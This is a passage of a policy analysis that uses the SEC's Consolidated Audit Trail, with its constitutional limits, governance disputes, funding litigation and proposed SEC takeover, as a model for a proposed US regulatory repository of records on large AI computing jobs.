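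A list of trades can also be revealing, but it usually shows less about someone's private life than a map of where they have been. The dissenting justices expected *Chatrie* to reach far beyond phones, with "seismic" effects on the law, CyberScoop (2026) reports. The majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in the case was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, so the ruling gives little guidance on how broad a lawful demand for data can be.

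Demands for a company's own records raise a different problem, which the Supreme Court addressed in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of their guests and show it to any police officer on demand. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four, because hotels could be punished for refusing without first having a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register. The Court has allowed looser rules for inspecting closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards.

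### How these cases would apply to compute

Both ways of overseeing compute would have to satisfy these cases, but at different stages. With a central repository, operators would most likely challenge the duty to report. The government could rely on *Shultz*, and its position would be stronger if Congress had ordered the reports and set a high threshold. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* would help the operators less, because those cases protect individuals' movements, and companies have weaker claims to privacy than people.

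If operators held the records, the dispute would come later, when the regulator asked to see them. *Patel* suggests that an operator must be able to object before it faces a penalty. If operators had two days to answer questions about a running job, a judge or other independent official would have to hear objections quickly. The delay caused by an objection would do less harm if the regulator already held hashes of the operator's logs. Surprise visits to a data center would probably need a warrant, unless the courts accepted computing as a fifth closely regulated industry.

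A customer that rents chips would have a weaker Fourth Amendment objection than the operator, because the third-party doctrine still covers most business records. A developer with its own data center has not shared its records with anyone, so the doctrine would not apply to it.

### What job records would expose

Few private individuals would appear in a repository of records on large computing jobs. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a customer would have to spend $1.4 million a year to reach the threshold of 700,000 chip-hours. Job records also contain nothing that people type into a chatbot. The main personal details would be the names of a customer's owners and contacts, and perhaps engineers' usernames from the scheduler's logs. The regulator could leave the usernames out.

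The business secrets are more valuable. From the invented job record for Sample Models Inc., a rival could work out that the training run cost about $80 million and that a new model might be ready within months. If the record showed that the job had stopped early and never restarted, the rival would also learn that something had gone wrong. Anthropic's refusal to publish its compute information suggests that developers regard such facts as sensitive.

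A foreign government would be more interested in where and when a model is being trained. A partly trained model becomes more valuable as training goes on, and weekly totals of chip-hours would show which site held a nearly finished model. Spies could then concentrate on that site, or saboteurs could choose the week when an interruption would do the most damage. Satellite pictures and news reports already show where the largest data centers are, but not usually what is running in them.

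Thieves could also trade on the data, as the EDGAR hackers allegedly did with earnings figures. Suppose a listed company rents out 100,000 chips at one site for $2 an hour each. The site would bring in about $393 million in a 13-week quarter if customers used 90 percent of the available hours, and about $262 million if they used 60 percent. Anyone who could read the site's daily reports would know weeks before the company's shareholders which figure was closer.

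A rival could also use telemetry to learn about the developer's methods. The timing of chip activity can show how long each training step takes and how often the developer saves its work. Traffic among the chips might help a skilled rival infer how the developer had divided the model across them.

US law restricts what officials may do with such secrets, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authorization, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information from the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential.

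Most of these secrets lose value with time. Once a developer has released a model, the dates of its training run matter much less. The regulator could replace each customer's weekly entries with a yearly total after, say, 12 months, and leave the details with the operator. But a regulator needs the latest entries to catch training runs in progress, and a thief would want those entries most.

### One store or many

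Splitting records among operators makes breaches more frequent but smaller. Suppose ten operators each hold a tenth of the records and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach each year. The chance that at least one of them loses its records in a given year is about 18 percent. A central store with the same 2 percent chance would be breached far less often, but each breach would lose all the records. On average, both arrangements would lose 2 percent of the records a year.

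The central store is riskier than this comparison suggests, because it would add to the operators' copies rather than replace them, roughly doubling the average loss from 2 percent to 4 percent. The complete set is also worth more to a thief than its ten parts separately. However, the percentages are invented, and the operators' risks are not independent, because many use the same software and one flaw could expose several.

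A thief interested in only one developer would probably still prefer to attack that developer's operator, which holds telemetry and perhaps the model itself. The central store would mainly attract someone who wanted to know about the whole industry, such as a foreign government.

| | Full repository | Weekly index | Records kept by operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one break-in yields | All large customers' jobs, with names | All large customers' totals, under codes | One operator's customers, perhaps with telemetry |
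| Who can see the records | Regulator's staff and each operator's own staff | Regulator's staff, for totals; operators' staff, for details | Operators' staff; officials see only the replies |
| How an official could misuse them | Look up any customer | Recognize a large customer and follow its totals | Send an unjustified request, which the operator would see |
| Where extra copies build up | Downloads | Downloads and replies | Replies |

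The regulator's staff would be a much smaller risk than the CAT's users. A compute regulator with 20 staff could require a second person to approve each search of a named customer, which would be hard to do in a system built for 3,000 people to use at once. It could also ban bulk downloads and add a few fake customers to the database. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to open their records, so anyone who did would trigger an alert. These measures would not stop an official from remembering a figure and repeating it to a friend at a rival company. Limits on trading the shares of AI and cloud companies, and on taking jobs with them, would reduce the temptation.

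A regulator's requests for records can also reveal confidential information. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and also develop models themselves, so if the regulator asked one of them about a customer, a competitor might learn that the customer was under investigation. The regulator could hide its interest by asking about several customers at once, but it would then collect records on companies it had no reason to suspect.

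## Who has the authority, who governs and who pays

An operator that must hand over business secrets will want to know who can change the repository's rules and who controls its budget. The CAT divides these powers among several organizations. Brokers pay the largest share of the costs but have no vote. This arrangement led to years of argument and a defeat in court. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to end the arrangement by running the system itself.

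### Who controls the CAT

The SEC ordered the SROs to build the CAT and oversees changes to the CAT plan. The SROs own CAT LLC in equal shares, and each has a seat on its operating committee, which sets the budget and proposes the fees.

| Organization | Role | Votes on the operating committee | Share of costs since the March 2026 funding order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Ordered the system and oversees the plan | None | None |
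| SROs | Own CAT LLC and set its budget | One each | One third |
| Brokers | Report orders and sit on an advisory committee | None | Two thirds |
| FINRA CAT | Runs the database under contract | None | None |

Those with power over the CAT have little reason to worry about its cost. The SEC can require a feature without paying for it, and the SROs can approve a budget knowing that brokers will cover most of it. Brokers have a strong reason to keep costs down, but they can only give advice and write comment letters.

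FINRA has complained about how the SROs' votes are divided. Each exchange has one vote, even when the same company owns several exchanges. The SEC's funding order of March 16, 2026 lists 27 SROs. Cboe and Nasdaq each own six of them, the New York Stock Exchange's group owns five, and MIAX owns four. These four companies therefore have 21 of the 27 votes, more than the two thirds needed to propose an amendment to the plan.

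FINRA has one vote, less than 4 percent of the total, but pays about 10 percent of the CAT's costs because it counts as the SRO for every off-exchange trade. Newer exchanges have not changed the balance of votes much. Legis1 put the number of SROs at 29 in November 2026, and if neither newcomer belongs to one of the four groups, those groups still have 72 percent of the votes.

The SEC could probably have dealt with FINRA's complaint more easily than with the brokers'. In 2022, ruling on a similar plan for distributing stock prices, a federal appeals court in Washington let the SEC limit each group of jointly owned exchanges to one or two votes. But the court struck down a requirement to give votes to people from outside the SROs, because the Securities Exchange Act authorizes only the SROs to act jointly.

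### The 2023 funding order

The SROs paid the whole cost of the CAT from 2012 until the first broker fees, according to CAT NMS Plan's *How is the cost of the CAT being funded?* Under the plan approved in 2016, brokers would contribute too, but their share would be set later. The plan would have charged exchanges by market share and brokers by the number of messages they sent.

To speed up the SROs' work, the SEC set target dates for four stages of it in May 2020 and said it would reduce the amount the SROs could recover from brokers if they missed those dates. Meanwhile, the SROs filed, withdrew and refiled proposals for the fees brokers would pay.

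The SEC approved the SROs' fifth proposal on September 6, 2023. The new formula, the executed share model, charged for completed trades instead of messages. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the SRO responsible for the trade would each pay a third. Brokers would also pay two thirds of the costs from earlier years, and the SROs would cover their third by cancelling loans they had made to CAT LLC.

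Charging by trades makes bills fairly simple to calculate but does little to discourage the activity that made the CAT expensive. A market maker that updates its options quotes thousands of times without trading adds thousands of records and pays no extra fee. The original formula would have given it a reason to send fewer updates.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against the order. In *Statement on Consolidated Audit Trail Revised Funding Model*, Uyeda (2023) pointed to the steep rise in costs and doubted that the model gave SROs and brokers the same reasons to control them. The other dissenter, Hester Peirce, objected that nobody with "financial skin in the game" would set or review the budget, because the SROs might avoid paying even their own third. The order let them ask the SEC for permission to charge that third to their member brokers, who would then pay for everything.

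### What the Eleventh Circuit decided

The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the order in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. They argued that the CAT itself was unlawful, that the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the full cost, and that its economic analysis was out of date. On July 25, 2025, a three-judge panel agreed with the last two arguments and struck down the order.

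The opinion in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025) found that the SEC's order contradicted itself. Under the order, both SROs and brokers had to fund the CAT, but the SROs could pass on all of their costs. In every earlier decision on the CAT, the SEC had assumed that the SROs would pay something. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons, and the SEC had done neither.

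The court also thought the SEC had ignored how full pass-through would affect the SROs' incentives. The SEC had argued that the SROs would keep costs down because they would pay a third of them. That reasoning fails if the SROs can recover their third from brokers. The SEC's figures showed that brokers would bear 77 percent of the costs if only FINRA passed on its share, and 100 percent if every SRO did.

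The SEC and the SROs replied that the agency could stop an unfair fee when an SRO applied to charge it. Brasher gave four reasons why this was not enough. Such fees take effect as soon as an SRO files them, unless the SEC suspends them. The review covers one SRO's fee rather than how the whole cost is divided. If the SEC decides not to open a review, nobody can challenge that decision in court. And the SEC had no record of past decisions to cite, since only FINRA had asked for full pass-through.

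The SEC's economic analysis was easier to challenge. The SEC had weighed the CAT's costs against its benefits in 2016, when it expected the system to be far cheaper to build and run. In 2023 it declined to redo the analysis, arguing that it was deciding how to divide the costs, not whether to have a CAT. The court held that an agency must consider major changes in the facts, particularly those it helped cause. The court did not find that the costs exceeded the benefits, and it accepted that a new analysis might leave the order's basic terms unchanged.

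The judges called the choice of remedy close. They cancelled the order rather than leaving it in place while the SEC revised it, partly because brokers could not have recovered fees they had already paid. They expected little disruption, since the CAT had operated for years without a funding order, but gave the SEC 60 days after the formal end of the case to prepare.

The court did not rule on whether the CAT is lawful, or even on whether the challengers had raised that argument in time, because it could decide the case on narrower grounds. The SEC stresses that the court found no fault with the division into thirds, which the challengers had not called unreasonable in their briefs.

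### Funding the CAT until 2028

CAT LLC filed a revised formula on September 5, 2025, before the court's judgment took effect on December 1. The revision kept the split into thirds but barred SROs from charging brokers a separate fee to recover the SROs' own share. CAT LLC first wrote that each SRO "agrees" not to file for such a fee. In December it changed this to "will" not file, because the earlier wording suggested that all the SROs had voted for the proposal.

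In late November CAT LLC told firms it was suspending its monthly invoices. It could keep operating on its reserve, but it warned the SEC not to assume that any SRO would lend it more money once the reserve ran out. It said there was significant uncertainty about whether the CAT could continue without a funding formula.

FINRA and Cboe wanted a temporary arrangement because the SEC was already reviewing the whole system, while CAT LLC wanted a permanent one. The SEC approved the new formula on March 16, 2026, but barred anyone from billing brokers for the CAT after March 31, 2028 unless the SEC acts again.

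The ban on pass-through only partly addresses the court's first objection, because it covers only direct fees. An exchange could presumably still raise its ordinary trading fees and spend the money on the CAT. Competition should limit this for exchanges, since brokers can often send their orders to a cheaper one, but FINRA has no direct competitor for its members' dues.

Opponents have filed another petition in the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10936), and groups that are not parties to the case have filed amicus briefs. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. A decision against the SEC could come when CAT LLC's reserve is low. If CAT LLC spends as it planned, it will have about $23.5 million of the reserve left at the end of 2026, enough to run the CAT for around two months.

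### What a broker pays on one trade

After the March order, the SROs filed new fees with the SEC. FINRA's fee covers budgeted costs from May 1 to December 31, 2026 (FINRA, 2026), and the 24X exchange filed a fee for the same eight months (SEC, 2026). In a separate filing, FINRA (2026) seeks to charge brokers for costs from before 2022 that had not yet been billed.

To set the current fee, CAT LLC divides the amount it needs to raise by the number of shares it expects the market to trade. An options contract usually counts as 100 shares because it gives its holder the right to buy or sell that many. The two brokers and the SRO each pay a third of the resulting rate.

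The table below uses this formula with round numbers, so its rates are illustrative and not those in the filings. The first column assumes that CAT LLC raises all of the roughly $15 million in fees it expected for 2026 through this charge, and that the market trades 4 trillion shares in the eight months. The second column assumes a full year at the March 2026 budget, with no money drawn from the reserve and 6 trillion shares traded.

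| | May to December 2026 | A full year without the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to raise | $15 million | $147 million |
| Shares traded (assumed) | 4 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Total fee per million shares | $3.75 | $24.50 |
| Each party's third | $1.25 | $8.17 |

In the earlier example, a customer bought 3,200 shares through Broker A. At the 2026 rate, Broker A would owe 0.4 cents for that purchase, the sellers' brokers would together owe another 0.4 cents, and the two exchanges would together owe the same. The total of 1.2 cents is too small for any investor to notice.

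A large trading firm that takes one side of a billion shares a day would pay $1,250 a day, or about $211,000 over the 169 trading days from May to December. Without the reserve, it would pay about $2.1 million a year. Brokers' bills will have to rise sharply when the reserve runs out, unless someone else starts paying.

### The SEC's proposal to take over

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, which obliges the SROs to operate the CAT together, and replacing it with a new Rule 17a-26. The proposal was published in the Federal Register four days later as File No. S7-2026-40. Exchanges and brokers would report largely the same information as they do now, but to the SEC or an organization it chose. The SEC would own the system and pay for it with money from Congress.

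In explaining the new rule, the SEC blames the long disputes over cost and priorities on a structure in which each exchange has one vote, the SEC has none, and those who pay for the CAT have never fully controlled what it does, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The rule would require the SEC to find the money for anything it asked the CAT to do.

The proposal would also keep the current limits on how far brokers' clocks may drift. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years.

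*SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the plan is meant to cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. That figure may include savings the SROs have already made, because the CAT's budget had already fallen by about $102 million between the first version for 2025 and the March 2026 version.

Most of the industry wants the change. SIFMA (2026) supports the proposal and had already asked in June for the SEC to fund the CAT through its own budget request. Legis1 reports that FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the exchange MEMX had also backed congressional funding. All of them, or their members, would stop paying CAT fees.

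They agree less about who should run the system. SIFMA has suggested that FINRA CAT could keep running it as a contractor to the SEC. Nasdaq and Cboe want all SROs to have equal access to the data, perhaps because they fear that FINRA would have an advantage if its subsidiary stayed in charge.

The American Securities Association also welcomed the proposal, which is a little surprising because one of the association's main complaints is that the CAT lets the government watch investors without a warrant. Brokers now report to a company that the exchanges own, and the SEC is one of the users of the data. Under the proposal, brokers would report to the government directly. That could strengthen the constitutional case against the CAT, even though it would settle most of the argument about fees.

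Better Markets, an investor advocacy group, is more cautious and wants the SEC to secure funding before it takes control of the audit trail, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). Comments close on January 25, 2027. The SEC has given no date for a final rule, but in August SEC chairman Paul Atkins expected that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027, according to FTF News. That would leave the SEC only a few months before brokers' fees end in March 2028.

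### The risk of depending on Congress

If Congress added the cost of the CAT to the SEC's budget, the money would still come from investors rather than taxpayers. Under Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC collects a fee on sales of securities and adjusts the rate so that the total matches its budget. The fee would therefore go up to cover the CAT. Exchanges and FINRA pay the fee and pass it on to brokers, who usually pass it on to the customers who sell. Investors would then pay in proportion to the dollar value of their sales, rather than the number of shares as they do now.

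If the SEC paid for the CAT from its own budget, the main difference would be that Congress decided the total each year. The SEC's budget has recently been a little over $2 billion, so the CAT at its 2026 cost would add around 7 percent. If Congress refused the increase, the SEC would have to shrink the CAT or take the money from work such as inspections and enforcement. Lawmakers who dislike the CAT could also attach conditions to the money. Elected politicians would then have more say over a system that collects every investor's orders, which some of its critics would consider an improvement.

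Congress also passes budgets late. When it misses the deadline, agencies generally have to continue at the previous year's level or send most of their staff home. The SEC sent most of its staff home during the government shutdown of October and November 2025. The CAT had its own funding at the time, so it did not depend on a vote in Congress. A future shutdown could leave the SEC unable to pay the contractor that receives the day's orders, unless it had paid in advance or the law made an exception.

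### Which law could require reports on computing jobs

The SEC first told the SROs to build the database and charge brokers part of the cost. The regulator in charge of a compute repository could not do the same, because it would have no equivalent of the exchanges. Data center operators have no legal duty to police their customers or each other, and no plan binds them to act together. The SEC's November proposal is a closer model because it relies on the regulator's power to demand reports directly.

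Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act has for decades given the SEC the power to prescribe which records exchanges and brokers must keep and which reports they must make. No comparable law covers companies that rent out AI chips, so a regulator would have to interpret an existing law broadly or ask Congress for a new one.

The Commerce Department took the first course in 2024. Its proposed rule for developers of large models relied on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information to assess whether American industry can support national defense. Section 705 is useful here because it covers companies that do no business with the government and restricts the release of confidential information they provide.

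Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would be a weak basis for a permanent repository of job records. A quarterly survey of a few developers looks reasonably like a study of an industry, but a system that searches every large customer's weekly use for undeclared training runs looks more like law enforcement. Since 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a judge would decide independently whether the section covers such a system. The maximum penalty for willfully refusing to answer is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be negligible to a company with a $140 million training run, although the threat of prison might deter it. The power to collect information also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

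Other laws cover only parts of the problem. The proposal on foreign cloud customers relied on the president's emergency economic powers, which require some foreign interest and so would not cover an American developer renting from an American operator. Export controls let the Commerce Department attach reporting conditions to exported chips, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, but give it much less power over how companies use chips in the United States.

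A state could require reports from the data centers in its territory. But the developer in the earlier example used sites in Ohio, Texas and Oregon, so each state would see only a third of the run, and the three would have to pool their records to see the whole run. A state might also struggle to enforce its rules on an operator's sites elsewhere.

Congress would therefore have to pass a new law for a repository to last. The 2024 proposal depended on an executive order, which a new president could revoke. The dispute over the CAT also suggests that the law should mention the repository explicitly. Congress never ordered the SEC to build a consolidated audit trail, so the SEC relied on its general powers. That is why opponents can still argue in court, 14 years after Rule 613, that the system is unlawful.

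Deciding how much detail to put in the law is harder. A short clause like Section 17 would let the regulator adapt its requirements as chips and training methods change, but operators could challenge each new request. If Congress listed every field, operators would have fewer grounds for a challenge, but the list could be out of date within a year or two. As a reasonable compromise, the law could name who must report, the few facts needed to add up a customer's use, and what officials may do with those facts. The regulator could then adjust the threshold and the technical format, but would have to return to Congress before collecting telemetry centrally.

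Operator-held records would need a law too. Without one, operators could delete their records, and customers' contracts might forbid them to answer a request.

### Who would run a compute repository

All three AI bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, so the department is the most likely home for the repository. It already handles export controls and confidential business information. But it also promotes American industry, so its leaders might hesitate to act on what the repository showed about a major exporter.

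Congress could instead let operators own the repository jointly, as the SROs own the CAT. This would spare the government the work of building it, and operators know their own systems best. But the owners would include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and a company they ran would hold the totals for their rivals' training runs. Votes would also be hard to allocate, because the smallest operators could outvote the three that supply most of the records if each operator had one vote, and those three would control the repository if votes were in proportion to chips.

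The regulator could also hire a contractor, as CAT LLC does. The SROs had to replace their first contractor, so the regulator's contract should give it ownership of the data and software. The regulator would depend on its contractor much less than the SROs do, because ten years of job records would fit on a few hard drives. It could keep the records on its own machines instead of renting storage from one of the companies it oversees.

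### How each source of money would affect behavior

The sums are small compared with the CAT's. If the repository needed $5 million a year, mostly for staff, and operators ran 10 million chips between them, an annual fee of 50 cents per chip would cover it. A run of 69 million chip-hours would account for about $3,900 in fees, compared with $140 million in rent. Nobody would move a data center abroad to avoid such a fee. But how the money is raised would still affect what the regulator asked for and whether it could say no to the companies it regulates.

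Funding the regulator with fees from operators would protect it if Congress missed a budget. But if the regulator could also set the fees itself, it would have little reason to economize, and operators, like the brokers, would pay for decisions they do not make. A fee charged per record would encourage operators to report several jobs as one, and a fee per reported chip-hour would slightly reward leaving some out. A fee per installed chip would be harder to avoid, because the regulator could check the count against the chip seller's records.

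If Congress funded the regulator, the regulator would have to justify its spending every year, but a lapse in funding could interrupt its oversight. The 2025 government shutdown lasted 43 days, nearly half the length of a 90-day training run. Operators' computers could keep sending weekly totals during a shutdown, but nobody would be at work to follow up on them. The SEC's current arrangement, in which Congress sets the budget and industry fees repay it, does not solve this problem. A compute law could solve it by letting the regulator keep six months of fees in reserve. CAT LLC's reserve kept the audit trail running for months after the company stopped sending invoices.

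The government would need the least money if operators bore their own costs, as brokers do with the blue sheets. Each operator would pay to keep its records and answer requests, so it would have a good reason to keep those costs down. But the regulator would not pay for the records it requested, so an official may well ask for ten years of logs when one week would be enough.

Other parts of US law deal with this by making the government pay. Federal agencies generally have to reimburse phone and internet companies for the reasonable cost of finding a customer's records, and a similar rule covers banks. At an assumed $2,000 per request, a compute regulator that asked for 20 names a month would pay operators $480,000 a year. That is affordable, but high enough to discourage an official from sending a hundred requests instead of one. Payment would make less sense when a developer with its own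 data center was answering questions about itself.

Under any of these arrangements, operators would probably pass most of their costs on to customers, who would have no more say than brokers have had over the CAT. Congress could give operators and customers some protection by requiring the regulator to publish an estimate of the total cost of reporting, including operators' staff costs, and to redo it whenever actual costs exceeded it by 25 percent. The SEC waited seven years to revisit its estimate for the CAT, then lost in court partly because it had declined to redo it.
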